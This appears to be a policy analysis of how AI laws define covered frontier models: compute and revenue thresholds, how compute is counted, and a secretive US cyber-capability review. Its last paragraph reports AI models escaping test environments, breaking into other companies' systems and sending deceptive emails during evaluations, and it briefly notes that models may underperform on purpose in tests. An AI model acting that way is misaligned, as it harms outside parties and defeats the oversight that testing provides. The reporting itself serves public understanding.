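| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency | The agency for compute, from 2027; the legislature for training cost |
| SB 53 | California Department of Technology | The legislature |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission |
| H.R. 9363, a federal bill for voluntary reporting | The director of a federal AI centre | The director |
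| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | A government agency, at least once a year | Undecided, with a possible role for the agency |

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an agency can act faster than a legislature and usually knows more about the subject, but companies have more legal grounds for challenging an agency's definition than one in a statute. California put its definition in a statute, which is more legally secure but slower to update as the technology quickly changes.

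The department must consider federal and international thresholds, how simple the test is, whether outsiders can verify the result, and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it. The last criterion favours compute over the capability-based definitions that Sexton and the Center for Data Innovation want.

Changing the threshold also cannot fix both kinds of error. Raising it would exclude models that have become ordinary, but also efficient models that are still dangerous. To cover Firm D, California would have to lower its threshold to less than a tenth of its current level, which would bring in many models that nobody is worried about.

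### The federal bills

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute, describes the draft's two tiers of developers. Both tiers require more than 10²⁶ operations of training, including fine-tuning. To qualify, a frontier developer must also have had $50 million in revenue the year before, and a large frontier developer $500 million. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year by licensed outside organisations. Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day.

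The $50 million revenue minimum would exempt small developers, but also well-funded ones with no products. The analysis gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with more than $3 billion in funding and no revenue, which could train a model above the threshold without having to tell anyone. SB 53 has no minimum revenue for its lower tier, so the same laboratory would be a frontier developer in California, though its duties would be light until it released a model.

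In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of the draft, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). In October, Politico published another draft, which Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim reports that both bills would preempt, or override, state frontier AI laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. If Congress passed either, state laws might no longer cover a developer that falls outside the federal definition.

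Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the leaked draft a translation of the company's policy framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, would cover developers that meet both of these conditions:

- They develop models "requiring more than" 10²⁵ training FLOP.
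- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Anthropic says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may make sense later.

### Would 10²⁵ FLOP cover start-ups?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, criticized the lower threshold the day after the leak. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

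On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter asking again for federal rules on all frontier AI companies (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). David Sacks commented again the same day. He said leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He argued that compliance costs would be harder for small developers to bear, which would help the large laboratories.

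The framework's answer is its second condition. Three invented examples show the difference it makes, alongside Firms A and C.

| Developer | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms A and C | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Covered |
| Laboratory: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $1.5bn on research | Frontier developer | Not covered | Covered |
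| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $60m from AI, $200m on research | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The same start-up with $600m from AI | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP no longer separates the leading developers from the rest. But under the framework, a start-up could pass that threshold and have no duties until it became a large business. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), a Chinese commentary, found that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would meet the framework's conditions today.

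The word "eventually" makes Sacks's case stronger, because the $500 million threshold rises with inflation but not with the AI market, so more companies will pass it as sales grow. The framework also has no rule for counting the compute behind a modified model. If a software company fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, it is unclear whether the company has developed a model requiring more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If it has, the rule could cover many successful software companies that never did a large training run. Counting only a firm's own compute would remove most of that risk, but it would also exempt firms that make dangerous changes with little compute.

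The argument about costs depends on how large they are. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company just over the threshold and 0.01% from one with $50 billion. Huxiu's commentary makes a similar complaint, that established companies already have the safety teams and procedures the draft would require, while a newcomer would have to pay for them all at once. That is a real advantage for Anthropic, which wrote the draft. The objection would be stronger if the duties applied to companies before they had much revenue.

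Sacks wanted the bill to cover fewer companies, whereas safety advocates wanted stronger duties for the companies it covered. Hashim and the people he quotes object that the draft would make a dangerous model hard to block, let evaluators certify themselves and override too much state law. Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the preemption language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the promise to revise the bill.

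Sacks has also suggested relying on product liability instead of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability needs no compute threshold, because a court decides who was responsible after a product has caused harm. It works less well for the disasters these laws address. If Firm D's model helped someone do $1 billion in damage, the firm probably couldn't compensate the victims, since its revenue is only $50 million.

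## What training compute catches and misses

The EU's AI Act and the American state laws identify frontier developers mainly by training compute. That works only if a model's abilities roughly follow the number of operations used to train it. Researchers have disagreed about whether they do since governments first proposed compute thresholds.

### Two views from 2024

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) argues that compute is the best first filter available. It starts from scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments, which show that a model's prediction error falls steadily as training compute increases. Models with lower error can usually do more, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it.

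Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud company can confirm it without learning how the model works. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. A developer that uses less compute to escape the law will generally end up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute to choose which models to examine, not to decide which precautions a developer must take.

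Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argued that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and that small models were overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. That comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little.

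The scaling laws have held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the best-known one, named after a Google DeepMind model, and reported "renewed confidence" in it. But these laws predict error, and abilities improve less smoothly than error falls. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of several models from their benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute and ability are clearly related, but not closely enough to sort models near a threshold.

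Hooker was right that a fixed compute threshold would become outdated quickly. Supporters of thresholds claimed that a developer would have to give up much capability to stay below one, and of their claims, this has held up worst.

### From a handful of models to hundreds

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 came from 12 developers. Most were well-known AI companies, but one was the Saudi oil company Aramco, a real counterpart to Firm C, the invented retailer. A rule based on a company's main industry would have missed Aramco.

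Only two of the models had an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP. The first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ but thought the true figure could be from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so outsiders could not tell whether it exceeded 10²⁶.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimates for the leading models of 2026 are rougher. David Sacks's figure of about 10²⁷ FLOP is plausible, since Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, a year after Grok 4 came out.

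This growth is what makes a fixed threshold cover more and more models. In any year, a few models use nearly as much compute as the largest one, and many more use a small fraction of it. A threshold close to the largest run covers only those few. For Grok 4, 10²⁶ FLOP was a fifth of the total. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the rate in Epoch AI's main projection, the largest run two years later would use:

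(5 × 10²⁶) × 4.6² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then be about 0.02% of the largest training run, and a developer far behind the leaders could exceed it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) turns these trends into counts of models above 10²⁶ FLOP:

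| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. That would be a lot of models for the EU's 36-person evaluation unit.

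Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model, so its figures leave out many models. But there are fewer developers than models, and California's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The number of covered firms should therefore grow more slowly than the table suggests.

### More capability from less compute

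A threshold can also miss capable models, partly because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research which found that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁵ after two and a half years.

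In February 2025, two developers released models trained with very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fourteenth of Grok-3's total, yet counts it among the best models of its time. The Claude estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, but even at the top of that range, Grok-3 used more than four times as much. Better data and later training probably explain part of the gap.

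Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that does not appear in its own total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model that learned partly from another DeepSeek model, R1. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800 chip running at 30% of its top speed, that buys at most:

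($6 million ÷ $2) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 30% ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute in the EU's upper threshold and about 3% of that in California's. Casper and colleagues object that the $6 million figure for V3 leaves out the cost of R1, and conclude that the true cost was much greater. However, DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so a full count would add only that further training.

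Developers can also distill a competitor's model. Anthropic has disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development in a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Nobody outside MiniMax knows how much the exchanges helped. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute.

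Open-weight developers have stayed fairly close to the leaders despite small budgets. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Denain and Wu's figures imply that Z.ai spent about $27 million on the final training of the models it released in the year to September 2025, compared with roughly $500 million for OpenAI's in 2024. GLM-5.3 came later and may have cost more.

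Training after the first large run, called pre-training, can also replace a lot of that run's compute. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as all later training. In late 2024 developers found better ways to train models to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an illustrative example in which a model needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of later training gives equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, such as coding, although OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it.

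The EU and California both count later training, but their totals can still understate a model's ability, because an operation used for reasoning training can add much more ability than one used for pre-training. This gap between compute and ability may narrow by itself. Once developers use as much compute for later training as for pre-training, they can no longer expand later training with little extra compute, and Epoch AI expected total compute to start growing again for that reason. Cursor has already passed that point with Composer 2.5, as most of the model's compute went into training on top of Kimi.

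Finally, a model can use more compute when it answers a question, such as by working through many possible solutions. No compute threshold counts this. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for each answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁶. The estimate is rough because it comes from experiments designed for other purposes. For its list of large models, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because compute used at answer time may have raised those scores.

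The extra cost recurs with every answer, so this is a poor way to run a chatbot for millions of people. But a criminal looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software needs only one good answer. The same model, with the same training compute, can therefore be harmless when a user spends $10 and dangerous when a user spends $100,000.

### The 15% rule for fine-tuning

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute. They noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and was repeated too often to keep measuring. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could stop just below a threshold and then fine-tune heavily. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, with rounds added together so that a series of smaller modifications could also reach the limit.

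The 15% comes from a calculation, not from fine-tuning experiments. Pistillo and Villalobos took data from the original Chinchilla study and put the random variation in a model's error at about 1%. They therefore required a 2% fall in error, to be 95% confident that a model had really improved. In their version of the scaling law, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the compute has to grow by a factor of:

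0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the random variation were 0.5%, a 1% fall in error would be enough, and the limit would be about 7%. The calculation also seems to treat all of a model's error as removable. In the Chinchilla formula, most of a large model's error is a fixed amount that no training can remove, and the 0.15 applies only to the rest. For a model like Chinchilla, a 2% fall in total error would take about three times the original compute, not 14.4% more.

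The rule is also a poor guide to most fine-tuning. The scaling law describes training on broad text, but people who modify a model usually train it for a narrow purpose, such as mathematics. A footnote in the paper cites one method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The 15% figure makes more sense as a guard against disguised retraining, where a developer continues the original run and calls it fine-tuning. For that purpose, it is stricter than the EU's one-third rule.

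### What to count

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and the usual estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Several choices can move a model across a threshold.

Developers run many experiments and abandon some large models. Denain and Wu found that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Counting all training and experiments could therefore raise a developer's compute total several times over. The increase would be smaller than the spending figures suggest, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

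**Synthetic data.** The EU counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the model that generates it. Casper and colleagues would count both if the developer trained that model for the project.

Suppose a start-up merges two open-weight models that each took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The EU's guidelines would count the compute used to train both, for a total of at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Casper and colleagues would count only the compute the start-up itself used, because it got the models for free and anyone else could do the same.

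A FLOP count treats every operation alike, whatever its numerical precision, but chips work faster with less precise numbers. By Denain and Wu's figures, an H800 can do 53% more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. An outsider who knows how many hours the chips ran, but not the precision, might estimate either 8 × 10²⁵ or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same run.

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for settling such questions:

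- Count all the compute and money a developer spends on a project, including abandoned models and any model it trains as a teacher for distillation.
- Leave out open resources made by others, but consider counting those the developer itself released within about the past six months.
- Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
- Accept reasonable estimates.
- Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
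- Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the law.
- Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

They reject the counting rules of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, because those rules exclude discarded work. Heim and Koessler had recommended the same rules and thought the details mattered little while compute was growing fourfold a year.

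The dispute over counting abandoned training runs is partly about the purpose of the count. An abandoned run adds nothing to the finished model except what the staff learned, so counting it makes compute a worse measure of capability. If abandoned runs count, a careless developer could pass the threshold with a weaker model than a careful developer would. But if the law ignores them, developers have a reason to label useful work as abandoned. An itemised report would help under either rule, because officials could at least see what a developer had left out.

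### One laboratory, two totals

Suppose a laboratory in California spends compute on a new model as follows:

| Work | FLOP | Stages named in SB 53 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁵ | Counted | Counted |
| Later training to improve reasoning | 1 × 10²⁵ | Counted | Counted |
| Writing private training data with an older model | 1 × 10²⁵ | Not counted | Counted |
| A large run abandoned halfway | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Not counted | Counted |
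| Safety tests | 0.2 × 10²⁵ | Not counted | Not counted |
| **Total** | | **7 × 10²⁵** | **1.05 × 10²⁶** |

The laboratory could defend the lower total by arguing that SB 53 mentions the original training run and later modifications but not synthetic data or abandoned runs. The state could answer that the act says what the total "shall include" but not what it excludes, and that the laboratory needed the other work to make the model. The law covers the laboratory as a frontier developer only if the higher total is used, even though both sides agree on every figure in the FLOP column.

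### Keeping a threshold useful

Raising the threshold as models grow would keep the number of covered models manageable, but Heim and Koessler give reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Reasons to raise it are that cheaper computing brings in smaller firms and that experience may show some covered models pose little risk. A model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one, so legislators who raise the threshold should have evidence that the models they exempt are harmless or that society has learned to cope with them.

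A relative threshold would rise automatically. Epoch AI already uses one to define frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released. A law could instead cover any model trained with more than a tenth as much compute as the largest. In Epoch AI's median projection, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would qualify. Hooker proposed a cutoff based on a percentile of the models released each year, and a risk index that combines several measures of performance, so that compute alone would not decide a model's status.

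Under this rule, a developer's duties would depend on what its competitors do, often in secret. A regulator could collect figures from the largest developers and publish one threshold for the coming year, so that firms could plan their training runs around it. The rule might still release firms too early. If the largest run reached 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁷, and neither Firm A nor Firm C would be covered, although their models would be as capable as before.

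Using compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggested, reduces the burden on firms that are wrongly included. A firm with a large but harmless model would have to notify the authorities and take some tests, but could then be excused from the other requirements. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends the same approach. However, the filter still misses models that fall below its threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust for distillation by assuming that it reduces the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. That would raise the total for Firm D, the small laboratory with near-leading cyber scores, from 8 × 10²⁴ to as much as 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold but still below California's. To cover a firm like D, a law needs a second criterion that does not depend on compute, such as the EU's power to designate a model. Officials can use that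 power only if they have evidence of what the model can do.

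## The American test of cyber capabilities

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers models based on their "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not mention training compute or revenue. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking.

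### From benchmark to designation

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes this process:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
2. They set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that standard.
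4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, makes the decision and must consult several other officials. The order does not make entirely clear what the decision includes. It mentions the decision just after the threshold, so the director might only set the passing score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the role more broadly, saying the director also decides whether each model passes.

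In the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although press reports usually describe them as a period before public release. A developer that gives a model to the government on 1 September, to partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October has waited 44 days before public release.

All of this is voluntary. By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also has no penalty for a developer that never asks about its model, so a developer that wants to underclaim can stay away. In the EU, a developer has to notify the Commission when its model passes the compute threshold.

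The test is also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the test.

### The framework nobody can read

The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with companies at the White House three days later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration has not published the framework, so what outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed people who were briefed.

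According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Various officials carry out the review, rather than a single agency. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

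*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan focuses on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear which other developers are covered. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Meta was at the meeting, but that does not show that any of its models qualify. It is also unclear whether the framework covers SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models.

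Of the four invented firms, probably only Firm A, the laboratory, has a covered model. Firm B's scores are middling, and Firm C, the retailer, scores below the leaders. Firm D's model has the near-leading cyber scores that the benchmark should detect, but it is exempt because it is open-weight. California's law also misses Firm D, but because its model used little training compute.

### The exemption for open-weight models

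The exemption comes from the framework, which reportedly also says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The order itself would allow the NSA to designate any model above the threshold.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. This can be used as an argument for leaving open-weight models out of the test, but it is a reason to test them before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish them. There are two other arguments for leaving them out. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an administration trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the AI race to China, and they say that open models do not yet match the best closed ones.

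Open models are also only six to seven months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's cyber index. If that gap holds, a capability that leads the government to review a closed model in January will be available by August in a model that anyone can download, and whose developer never had to consider a review. Nolan points out that the rule exempts from review the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials. This changes little, because Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA. The exemption matters more for American developers, who might have taken part.

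Nolan reports that some of those developers are unhappy to be exempt because they fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". If they are right, developers will have the same reason to overclaim as European fund managers had, and may ask for reviews of models that do not need them.

### Reasons for secrecy

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The first 132 pages it received were almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government withheld everything else it had found, 30 records totaling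 60 pages, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

The government had to list what it withheld, and the list is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes three kinds of record:

| Record | Date | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", seven pages | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; confidential advice within the government |
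| Draft of an executive order on AI security, seven pages | 24 May | Confidential advice within the government |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government says disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim as of early November.

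The messages also show that officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, though the list does not include the model's name.

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test itself. If developers knew the tasks, they could train their models on them, and the scores would mean little. A detailed set of attacks could also help criminals, and a list of partners might reveal a company's customers. These reasons are weaker for the rule that determines who is covered. The NSA could keep its test networks secret and still publish that rule, saying, for example, that it covers models able to break into a well-defended company network without human help.

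A published threshold would have some drawbacks, because foreign governments would learn from it what the NSA thinks models can do, and a developer could aim just below it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is classified and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". But the order does not classify the framework, the document that sets out how a developer takes part.

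### Notice, incumbents and equal treatment

Critics object to the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations of the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argue that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories, because the White House showed the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

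A small developer whose model is far below the threshold loses little by not seeing the rules. The problem is greater for a small developer that is catching up, because it cannot tell whether to leave a month free before its next launch or what security it would need during a review. Its larger competitors can plan for both.

How much this matters depends on how voluntary the framework is. The Center for American Progress argues that it is voluntary "in name only". On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them at the time. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wider release. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

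The export controls came from a different legal power, and the Center for American Progress accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer would be unwise to ignore what happened to Anthropic. The administration was already fighting the company in court over a military contract dispute, so some critics suspect that it treats companies differently for political reasons. Neither the critics nor the government can use the framework to settle this. If the threshold were public, a developer that had to wait could at least check whether a rival with the same score had also waited.

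### What a capability test can measure

These objections are about how the administration runs its test. A regulator could still choose models by capability while publishing the rules and making them mandatory. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous is a better basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order was.

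The main advantage of such a test is that it measures something close to the risk itself. It would flag a capable model even if distillation from a stronger one had reduced the compute needed to train it, and it would not flag a retailer's large but mediocre model just because it was expensive. Officials can use compute as a first filter, but not to identify which of the models that pass it are good at hacking.

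The disadvantage is that the answer comes late. The order lets developers ask about models under development, but officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. That makes sense for a test of the finished product, since later training could change the result, but it also means a developer could have been using the model internally for months before anyone outside tested it. The limits on employees' access apply only during the review.

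The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the threshold is a 50% chance of success, the model falls below it with one attempt and passes it with 100. A criminal can usually keep trying, so the result with 100 attempts is often the relevant one, but a regulator has to choose some limit. Better tools, such as software that lets the model run programs and keep notes, also raise the chance of success. A developer could release new tools months after the test and make an exempt model more capable without further training. A model may also perform below its true ability during the test.

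Whether a model near the threshold passes depends partly on luck. If the threshold is 60%, a model that would solve 57% of all possible tasks of the relevant kind would still pass about 31% of the time on a test of 100 tasks, and about 3% of the time on a test of 1,000. But tests tend to be short because good cyber tasks are expensive to build. Each one may need its own network of computers with realistic flaws.

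Finally, once most new models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, the agency can no longer use it to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The agency then has to write harder tasks and decide what score on the new test equals the old threshold. The order directs agencies to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, which suggests that its drafters expected this.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

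A threshold can be absolute, such as 60 points on a fixed test, or relative to the best model. The Center for American Progress calls the usual definition of a frontier model "a moving relative benchmark" because it compares each model with the most advanced current models. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative.

The difference appears as models improve. In this example, the four invented firms' models keep the same scores, while the best score on the market rises from 80 this year to 95 next year. The relative rule covers any model within 10 points of the best. The example omits the exemption for open-weight models.

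| Model | Score | Absolute rule, 60 or more | Relative rule this year, 70 or more | Relative rule next year, 85 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Firm D | 74 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Firm C | 55 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Firm B | 45 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Both rules give the same result this year. Next year the relative rule stops covering A's and D's models, even though they can still break into the same systems. If B then trains a new model that scores 65, only the absolute rule covers it.

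Like a relative compute threshold, a relative capability rule keeps up with the market without amendment. The security argument for it is that the most dangerous abilities are often the newest, because defenders have not had time to prepare. Once companies have fixed the flaws that an 80-point model can find, another model with the same score adds little danger. This argument holds only if the flaws are fixed, and rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, a concern in the order itself, tend to be slow to update their systems.

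An absolute rule fits the harm better, but like a fixed compute threshold, it covers more models each year unless the agency raises the threshold. To do that, the agency would have to explain why an ability that was dangerous last year no longer is. A relative rule conveniently spares officials that explanation, but it is not clear that this benefits anyone else.

The framework seems to combine a relative rule with an absolute one. "State-of-the-art" is relative, "national security risk" sounds absolute, and a model apparently has to meet both. This excludes harmless models, but it also stops covering a dangerous model as soon as enough better ones appear, unless officials interpret "state-of-the-art" loosely. An absolute threshold seems safer for a law meant to prevent serious attacks.

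### Who should run the test

A developer can test earliest and knows the model best. It can switch off safeguards, try different training methods and use as much computing power as it likes. But it also has the most to gain from a low score, and an outsider who receives only the score cannot tell how hard the developer tried.

A private evaluator can repeat the developer's tests and add its own if the developer gives it enough access. But it may depend on developers for its income, and it would normally have no access to classified tasks. The government has those tasks, along with intelligence about real attacks, and can compare models from competing companies on the same test. The government still has to rely on the developer to submit the same model for testing that it will release.

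The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under the order, the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess, and government agencies would still make the final decision. However, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the AI companies.

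Testing AI models' hacking abilities is also dangerous, whoever does it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from the developer's own tests. Nolan describes two further cases. In one, a mistake by the private evaluator Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. In the other, during July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, both of which make a test more realistic. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

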